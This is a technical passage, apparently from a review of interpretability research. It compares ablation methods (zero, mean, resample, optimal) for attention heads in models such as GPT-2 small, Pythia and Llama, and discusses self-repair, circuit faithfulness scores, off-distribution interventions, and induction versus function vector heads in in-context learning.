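Vaidyanathan and colleagues independently checked whether these heads already reduced the model's preference for the correct name before the ablation. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, once in the intact model and once with the name movers ablated. In the table, a positive effect means that the head increases the model's preference for the correct name.

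| Head | Slope in the dose experiment | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | −0.89 | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| L11H2 | −0.13 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L10H2 | −0.08 | +0.05 | +0.31 |

L10H7 fits the argument best. Its effect rose by 1.52, and 1.25 of that came from losing its opposition to the correct name. L11H2 also opposed the correct name before the ablation, but losing that opposition only explains the rise to zero, and the remaining 0.24 is new support. L10H2 did not oppose the correct name, so its whole increase is new support. The backup heads that most resemble name movers, L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10, changed by no more than 0.02.

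The logit difference can drop by the same small amount whether a later head stops opposing the correct answer or starts supporting it, so researchers need to measure that head's effect both before and after the ablation. In GPT-2 small, the compensation includes both reduced opposition and new support.

The remaining heads can also make the effect of an ablation worse instead of compensating for it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads outside the 26-head circuit together add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is ablated.

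### Opposition without any ablation

Components often oppose each other in intact models, which makes the general argument more plausible. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other in most model families, though not in GPT-2, and that the reversal grows roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output. In OLMo 7B, the reversal was absent 5% of the way through training and had appeared by 21%, so the model learned it from ordinary text.

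*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured opposition in individual neurons and attention channels. Across 18 models, the contributions that lower the predicted token's logit add up to a median of seven times the net contribution. Oskin attributes them mostly to the way a model carries information between layers and keeps its residual stream organised, and does not think the opposing components form a rival circuit. In the model he studied most closely, three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the state it receives, whichever token the model is about to predict. An ablation could therefore release plenty of opposition, but the total does not show how much of it depends on any particular head.

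The work on interaction terms also supports a gradual response. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved a head's output step by step from its original value to its replacement, the interaction between that head and the rest of the model grew roughly linearly. This is unsurprising given their mathematics. For a smooth network, the interaction is the product of the change in the head's output, the change in everything that bypasses the head, and the average curvature of the later computation. If the curvature stays about the same, the interaction must grow in proportion to the change in the head's output.

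### Whether the dose explains the noise

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies greatly from token to token and concluded that it probably has no single clear mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, and that much of the variation comes from uncontrolled doses. On their account, an ablation at dose λ raises a counterweight's contribution by (1 − λ) times the size of its slope. If the slope is −0.3, a resample draw at +1 produces no compensation, the zero ablation at −0.33 produces 0.4, and a draw at −1 produces 0.6. Depending on the dose, the same component could therefore appear to repair a lot or not at all.

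This could explain some of the scatter, but nobody has shown that it does so on ordinary text. A token in a web page has no natural partner prompt, so there is no difference between two activations from which to calculate a dose. When more than two answers are possible, the dose also depends on which later component reads the signal, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. They present the extension to other settings as a conjecture.

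Normalisation is another problem for a single explanation, because it can compensate for a lost head without any counterweight. In the true-or-false experiments, Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked. But those experiments replaced the core's activation with values based on the partner prompt, which need not shrink the residual stream as deletion often does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation still matters after deletion, so their result doesn't contradict that part of Rushing and Nanda's account.

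## When the result depends on what replaces the head's output

In Google's Gemma-2-2B, one attention head looked essential to a feature under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. In 2026, an amateur researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12, using the network to split the layer's activations into thousands of simpler features. One feature activated when a word or phrase appeared a second time within a short stretch of text, as one would expect if induction heads fed it. The researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on sequences with a repeated token and measured the feature's activity.

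| Head in layer 12 | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | about 0 | +14% |

After the zero ablations, the researcher had half drafted a post presenting head 3 and the feature as a circuit. But mean-ablating any of these four heads did not reduce the feature.

This is one spare-time study of one layer in one model. The reversal appeared in three separately trained autoencoders, but the percentages come from a single run, and the researcher did not try resample ablation. The methods agreed in another case, where ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30% with either replacement.

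The result does not show that mean ablation gave the right answer for head 3. The average came from the same sequences, all of which repeat a token, so it may have preserved some of the signal being tested. Wang and colleagues chose their reference sentences for the name task to avoid this problem.

### Why the replacements disagree

Researchers replace a head's output with a vector of zeros to represent missing information, but the head may never output zeros on any text. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that such an unusual value can act as a strong signal to later components. A model could learn to treat zeros as missing information if its training randomly switched heads off, but Li and Janson note that such training would produce a different model from the one under study, and probably a more redundant one.

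Replacing a head's output with its mean seems safer because the mean is a reasonable guess at an unknown value. Li and Janson show that it is the best guess if everything after the head is linear and the error is a squared distance. Otherwise it can be a poor one. Suppose a head writes +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and the only later component that reads it squares the value. The mean is 0, so that component gets 0 after the replacement, although it gets 1 on every prompt when the head is intact.

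| Replacement | Value the later component receives | Its square | Correct square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant of +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

The head's output encodes which half a prompt belongs to, but nothing uses that information. Zero and mean ablation still cause damage because they give a later component a value it never receives in normal use.

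Resample ablation avoids values that the head never produces, but it can give the model false information about its input. In an example from Li and Janson, a classifier distinguishes two inputs using a single component. Without that component's information, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of 50%, and its KL divergence from the intact output would be 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the divergence is infinite.

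The same thing happens in a real model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, its accuracy was 0%, because those values favored a wrong answer.

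### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose using whichever constant does the least damage. Let M(x) be the intact model's output on input x, M(x, a) its output when the component's value is a, and L a measure of the distance between two outputs. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's inputs

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation prompts no longer falls.

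Optimal ablation replaces a head's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other total ablation, meaning one whose replacement is independent of the input, can have a lower average loss. Zero and mean ablation also insert constants, so they can at best match it. Resample ablation inserts a randomly drawn value, so its expected loss is the average of the losses those values would cause as constants. If three equally likely values would cause losses of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04, drawing among them gives an expected loss of 0.07, while always using the third gives 0.04.

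Like the replacement values in other total ablations, the optimal constant contains no information about the input. If another total ablation does more damage, Li and Janson therefore attribute the extra damage to spoofing rather than to the loss of the component's information.

They compared the methods on the name task, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately. The loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's output. The table also includes counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, and so is not a total ablation.

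| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this loss, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant than zero would avoid about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Mean ablation does better, but a better constant would still avoid two thirds of its damage. Using these losses to measure the value of a component's information therefore usually overestimates it, by an amount that varies between components.

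The last column is weaker evidence for optimal ablation. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods where closely matched prompts exist, but it isn't a ground truth. The two methods also give similar losses for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under optimal ablation, so they disagree strongly about some components.

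### Whether the smallest loss is the right target

Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform without a head's information about the input. Li and Janson argue that "importance" should mean this. But researchers often want to know how much the intact model relies on the head, and the two quantities can differ when other components can take over.

Li and Janson concede their method may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name movers are at least close to a counterexample, and they occur in the task Li and Janson used for their comparison. If one constant leads the backups to copy the name and another does not, the optimisation will select the first, which makes the ablated name mover look less important.

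The optimal constant can also supply any signal that is the same across the task's prompts. Suppose a head signals on every prompt that a name should come next. A constant can provide that signal, so the head's optimal-ablation loss would be near zero even if the model could not do the task without the head's output. Mean ablation can miss the head's role for the same reason.

Fitted constants could also produce the behaviour through unrelated parts of the model. Li and Janson tested this by keeping random circuits of 400 to 500 connections and ablating everything else. After a short period of fitting, the random circuits had a loss of 2.72 on the name task, compared with 0.18 for a circuit selected by a search. Random circuits did even worse under mean ablation, with a loss of 4.53. Fitting the constants therefore helps a bad circuit somewhat but does not create the behaviour.

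This check rules out large-scale overfitting, but not the activation of backups, which are real mechanisms for the task. A large optimal-ablation loss is therefore good evidence that the model needs a head's information, if gradient descent has found a nearly optimal constant. A small loss shows only that the model can do without that information when it receives a suitable constant instead.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

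The choice of replacement also affects tests of whole circuits. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task scored 87% on a faithfulness test, which Miller and colleagues later varied.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablating connections between components instead of whole components | Higher |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablating at every token position instead of following the circuit's positions | Lower |
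| Averaging over a larger reference set | Higher |
| Using only prompts in which the second name is the one that recurs | Lower |
| Calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

The difference in the second row is statistically significant only when the test ablates whole components. The first row matters because ablating a head changes what every later component receives, while ablating a connection changes the input of only one of them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so Miller and colleagues think that testing those connections at those positions best matches the original hypothesis. The circuit's median score on that test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone usually favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues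 would have been much less confident in the circuit if they had seen such a score, and might have included different connections.

The last row of the table differs only in the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely in the real circuit, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

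Li and Janson found that the replacement also affects how well this circuit compares with others. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than this circuit's. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, automated searches found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower.

Miller and colleagues explain part of this sensitivity with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so the circuit doesn't need the connection.

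Earlier researchers had judged three automated search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the searches used resampling, and all three had seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues judged them against the resample-ablation circuit instead, and adapted two of them to test single connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

In the name task, zero ablation can disable whatever makes GPT-2 small predict a name next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that in place and tests what makes the model predict one name rather than the other. If a head matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the two results need not conflict. The model may depend on the constant part of the head's output, or setting the output to zero may itself have disrupted the model.

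Some researchers prefer zero ablation because mean ablation can have too little effect. In a pilot experiment on a small reasoning model, *Thinking Sparks!* found that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. This finding gives some reason to expect clearer differences from zero ablation, but it isn't evidence that those differences reflect what the heads compute.

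Intervening at the wrong point in the code can matter as much as the choice of replacement value. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared zeroing each head correctly with a faulty procedure, taken from existing code that nobody had checked, which zeroed a slice of the layer's combined output. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects of the two procedures correlated at only 0.057 across all 144 heads, and the procedures shared none of their five most important heads.

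### Conclusions that survive a change of method

Some findings hold whichever replacement researchers use. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples add one to every sum, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Ablating a set of heads made the model return to ordinary addition. Its accuracy on the shifted sums fell to 0% and its accuracy on ordinary sums rose to 100%, under zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method specific to each prompt.

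The agreement is good evidence that the model needs these heads to follow the examples. The model also still added correctly after the ablation, which would be surprising if the ablation had merely caused general disruption.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, zeroing the components that recurred across a task's examples lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set of the same size and composition. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked first among 24 groups of components for recalling facts, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or values from another prompt.

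These conclusions are about groups of components, or about one component whose effect is clearly larger than the others', so they can hold even if the size of each effect changes considerably. A much smaller change could overturn a claim that one head drives one feature, as the Gemma example shows.

### Combinations of activations that never occur

Even when several methods agree, they may share a flaw. Each changes one component's output and leaves the others as they were, so the resulting combination may be off-distribution, meaning no natural input would produce it.

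In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple case that combining parts of natural activations can produce an activation the model would not naturally produce. Suppose a model's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Swapping single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural activations for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

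They also measured three common interventions on language models: shifting activations along the average difference between two classes, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between two inputs. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution. None of them ablates a head, but Li and Janson argue that nearly any change to a single component has the same effect, because the values of a model's components almost determine one another.

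The objection that an activation is "off-distribution" is too broad to be useful by itself. If the unusual part of the activation doesn't affect later components, the model's output doesn't change, and Grant and colleagues call the departure harmless for many claims. They call it pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive.

Their example is a small network with three hidden units. It assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. The experimenter takes the average difference between the classes' activations and adds it to the B inputs' activations, to make the network classify those inputs as A.

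| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works on both B inputs, but on the first it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. An experimenter who saw only the network's answers would conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises class A, which would be wrong for this input.

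Such a change can also go unnoticed if the network is tested only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. After the intervention, the network still answers A when this number is below 0.75 but switches to C above it. Without the intervention, it never answers C when the number is below 1.

As a partial remedy, they added a penalty that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without lowering the intervention's success rate. They warn that a smaller departure may still activate an otherwise unused pathway, and they offer no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

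### Looking for unused pathways in language models

Toy networks show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Researchers have disagreed about how often it occurs in subspace patching, which swaps selected directions of an activation between two inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues constructed cases in which the swap succeeds through a dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice.

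In a normal model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen therefore added pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so the models' answers stayed the same, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and repeat an intervention to see whether its success had depended on the pathways. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing the right verb form and choosing "he" or "she".

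On the pronoun task, measuring how far the changed activation lay from natural ones did not reveal which successes depended on a planted pathway. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking these out, where 0.5 is chance, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in the activation change the model's decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

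They had more success with a test of later MLP neurons. It forces each neuron to stay within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version did better in some of these cases, but still did no better than chance for Qwen on the pronoun task.

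Interventions that researchers optimise for success are especially likely to work through such pathways. On the pronoun task, researchers searched for the best direction to swap. When a planted pathway pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through that pathway, so a high success rate was no evidence about the model's own mechanism. The same concern applies in principle to optimal ablation, which also involves searching for a value that produces a desired output, although Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation.

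In the same check on models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, which had to avoid the most effective direction and the main direction of variation. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 successes depended heavily on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because without a planted pathway they cannot confirm that the model never uses the mechanism.

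The low figure is reassuring only about pathways that the check can detect. Among successes that came from the wrong mechanism in the models with planted pathways, the check caught 80–94% of those involving neurons with out-of-range values, but at most 2.6% of those involving unusual combinations of in-range values.

The evidence also applies only indirectly to heads. Liu and Chen changed the residual stream at one token position and studied interventions that produced an expected answer. In a head ablation, an unused pathway could instead cause damage unrelated to the head's function, or hide damage caused by losing that function. Their closest equivalent to resample ablation was a full patch, which replaces the whole residual stream at one position with its value from another prompt. None of the successful full patches depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. But the parts of a full patch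 are consistent with one another because they all come from the same prompt, while replacing one head's output leaves the outputs of the other heads in its layer unchanged. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss an unused pathway that runs through other attention heads.

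## Induction heads, function vector heads and learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable model will usually write "small", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. The model's weights don't change, so attention heads have to carry information about the task from the examples to the last position. Researchers have credited two kinds of head with this ability. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Function vector (FV) heads produce an output that encodes the task shown in the examples.

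Ablation is the main causal evidence for both claims, and the results conflict. Heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so removing one kind may also damage the other. Researchers have also used "in-context learning" for two different measurements, and the choice between them can reverse which kind of head appears more important.

### Scoring the heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. To score a head for induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came just after the first occurrence. With rᵢ for a token in the first copy, r′ᵢ for its repeat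 and A for the attention weight, the score is

induction score = average over i of A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

A head that always attends to the expected token scores 1. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot score well by predicting which word would make sense next.

This score depends only on where a head attends. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also requires an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attend like induction heads but lower that logit. The score counts these as induction heads, although removing them could make copying easier.

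Two research groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, discovered function vectors at about the same time. Yin and Steinhardt used the Todd group's procedure to score FV heads:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten examples, and average the head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output set to the average from step 1, and measure how much this helps the correct answer.

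With f for the model's output and y for the correct answer, the score is

FV score = f(shuffled prompt, head set to its task average)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y]

Suppose a model gives "small" a probability of 0.10 after shuffled pairs of opposites, and 0.25 when one head's output is replaced with its average output over prompts for the task. The head's FV score on that prompt is the difference, 0.15. The average keeps what the task's prompts have in common and averages out what differs between them, so a head that only copies a specific word from each prompt should have a low FV score.

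Yin and Steinhardt defined a model's induction heads as the top 2% of heads by induction score and its function vector (FV) heads as the top 2% by FV score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and the FV heads slightly deeper. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for FV score.

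### How induction heads came to be credited

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, measured in-context learning on ordinary text. They compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th, because a model that learns from context should predict later tokens better. They applied this measure to 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

In the larger models, the gap between the two losses grew suddenly, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, which is expected because an induction head normally depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

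Both changes could have had a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest, for example, that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction possible along with much else. They therefore altered the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the previous position:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1, and the mixed keys let a single layer do induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. These results are better evidence than the coincidence in time, although mixed keys could also help other mechanisms that depend on pairs of neighbouring tokens.

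They also zeroed heads one at a time in small models with up to six layers. In the models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the loss gap. These experiments kept later attention patterns fixed at their values from the intact model, so the figures leave out whatever a head contributes by changing where later heads attend.

In a model without MLPs, the heads' contributions to the logits essentially add up, apart from normalisation, so it makes sense to measure them one by one. Olsson and colleagues warn that this fails in models with MLPs, where in-context learning is a complicated function of which heads are missing. Removing a head might shift the input to an MLP and disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. Or an MLP might use two heads but work nearly as well with either one alone, as in an OR gate.

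For this reason, they called the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs. They did not ablate heads in their large models, so their evidence for induction heads there consisted of correlations, a few examples and the resemblance to small models. One example was a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that scored highly for induction but also recognised categories. It was shown lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. The head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type.

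### Few-shot tests in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt. They ranked each model's heads by how strongly they attend like induction heads on repeated random tokens, then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

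In one task, the model had to label a sequence of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. The table gives accuracy after ten examples. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model and share of heads | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Induction attention blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 1% | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, 3% | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
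| InternLM2-20B, 1% | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| InternLM2-20B, 3% | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |

Removing about ten induction heads from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, lowered performance by 31.6 percentage points, the largest drop from a 1% ablation on any of these pattern tasks. Removing as many random heads lowered it by 5.4 points. On standard language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gains from having ten examples instead of none. On a task of judging whether a sentence is subjective, ablating 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced that gain by 63.8% for induction heads and 11.8% for random heads. The exception for this model was a hate-speech dataset, on which ablating induction heads reduced the gain no more than ablating random ones.

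The fourth column shows the effect of a narrower intervention. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to the labels, colons and line breaks that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. This caused most of the performance loss of a full ablation in Llama-3-8B, and usually a larger loss than full ablation in InternLM2-20B. The heads' attention to those positions therefore matters for the task. Whether they use it to copy is less clear, because a head that identifies the task from the examples would also have to attend to the labels.

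Crosbie and Shutova did not measure function vector scores, so some of the heads they removed may have acted as both induction heads and function vector heads. They also note that no targeted ablation could show that induction is the only mechanism behind few-shot learning.

### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt designed their experiment to separate the two kinds of head. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, in order of induction score or FV score, and compared the results with those from ablating random heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt, and calculated the FV scores for this experiment on 26 other tasks.

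Averaging a function vector (FV) head's output over prompts from a single task would preserve the task signal that the head is supposed to carry. Yin and Steinhardt replaced head outputs with averages over their task dataset, and report that their findings also held when they instead used zeros or the output of another randomly chosen head.

In the first round, ablating function vector (FV) heads did the most damage, followed by induction heads and then random heads. As the researchers removed more heads, the damage from ablating induction heads approached that from ablating FV heads. But the two sets of ablated heads also overlapped more and more, so the researchers repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When they ablated induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for FV score, and when they ablated FV heads, they skipped any in the top 2% for induction score.

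| Heads removed | Loss of few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Induction heads | More than from random heads |
| Induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | About the same as from random heads |
| FV heads | Large |
| FV heads, sparing the top induction heads | Still large |

Ablating induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads harmed few-shot learning about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating induction heads without keeping the top function vector heads would have suggested that few-shot learning depends on induction heads, because it would also have removed heads that score highly as both types.

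Excluding heads that are both induction heads and function vector (FV) heads from the ablation does not show which function makes them important. It might be the FV function, as Yin and Steinhardt conclude, or induction might matter only in heads that also have the FV function. Ablating the remaining induction heads measures their contribution only if the intact FV heads do not compensate for their loss. The experiment shows that a larger model can do without most of its induction heads while its FV heads are intact, but not that induction contributes nothing.

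Exclusion protects only the top 2% of heads for induction, which is about 20 of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B, while a 20% ablation removes about 205. A large FV ablation can therefore include many heads that rank just below the top 20, and some of its damage may come from losing those heads' induction. This is less of a concern for smaller ablations.

Comparing the two kinds of heads is also difficult because their scores select heads in different ways. The induction score measures how much a head attends to certain positions in random text. The FV score measures how much a head improves answers to few-shot prompts, so one would expect FV heads to matter more for those answers. Using separate tasks for the scores and the ablations prevents the selection from fitting particular tasks, but FV heads still have an advantage on few-shot prompts in general. This makes their large effect less surprising,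 but it doesn't explain why the strongest induction heads matter no more than random ones.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence about what FV heads do. Yin and Steinhardt gave models prompts with shuffled answers and inserted the sum of the average outputs of each model's top FV heads for the task into the residual stream, a third of the way through the model. In most models, though not in Pythia-2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling, so the heads' combined output is enough to specify the task.

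Ablating induction heads and ablating FV heads had similar effects in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, but the effects differed more in larger models. FV scores showed no clear trend with model size. They were very low in the 70-million-parameter model, which may be too small to develop FV heads, but they were also low in Llama 2, one of the largest models tested. A steady rise in FV scores therefore can't explain why FV heads matter more under ablation in larger models.

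### The choice of metric

Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations with exclusion on 10,000 passages from the Pile, this time measuring the loss gap between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now changed this gap more than removing FV heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind changed the gap little more than removing random heads did.

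Induction heads could therefore drive in-context learning as measured by the loss gap but not as measured by few-shot accuracy. This is plausible because names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so a head that copies them helps more as the passage gets longer. In a prompt about opposites, however, the right answer usually appears nowhere in the examples, so a head that can only copy can't supply it.

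The loss gap can also grow when a model gets worse, because it is the difference between two losses. For example, a model might have a loss of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, a gap of 0.4. If ablating a head that helps with ordinary prediction raises these losses to 3.5 and 2.9, both predictions are worse but the gap grows to 0.6. The later loss rises less because some of the late tokens can still be predicted from repetition. Olsson and colleagues offer this explanation for a strange result in their small attention-only models, where ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads increased the measured in-context learning.

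Another finding by Olsson and colleagues suggests that the loss gap is a poor measure of few-shot ability. After induction heads have formed, the gap is about 0.4 in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. Large models are far better at learning tasks from examples, but most of their advantage in predicting text appears within the first ten tokens, and the gap is measured only from the 50th token onward. They described both ways of measuring in-context learning and chose the loss gap because it did not depend on a particular choice of tasks.

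Yin and Steinhardt think their results differ from earlier ones mainly because of the metric. The metric can't explain why they differ from Crosbie and Shutova's, since both studies measured few-shot accuracy. For that difference, Yin and Steinhardt point to heads that score highly as both induction heads and FV heads. This overlap may be part of the answer, but in seven of their own models the top 2% of induction heads included no top FV heads, so excluding FV heads would not have changed ablations of 1% or 2%. If Llama-3-8B is similar, the overlap would not explain why Crosbie and Shutova found such a large effect from removing 1% of its heads.

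### Tasks that copying can solve

Differences between the tasks may explain more of the disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's letter task, the answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", and both words appear several times in the prompt, so a model can answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translating a word, require an answer that the prompt does not contain.

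Induction heads matter a great deal when the task is only copying. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave three Qwen2.5 models long sequences built from a few random tokens. The tokens recurred in several fixed orders, so the token after "c" might be "a" in one order and "b" in another. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect on any of the three models.

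An induction head that treated every earlier "c" alike could not solve this task. Saanum and colleagues found heads in later layers that learned, over the course of the sequence, to attend to what followed "c" in the matching order. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they ablated a head that attends to the previous token and measured the attention of an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed "c", but it attended hardly any more to those from the matching order than to the others. This showed what the ablated head had supplied, which the drop in the model's accuracy alone would not have shown.

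These results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, since the sequences have no task to infer beyond the repetition. But the results rule out the broader reading that induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters no longer do anything important.

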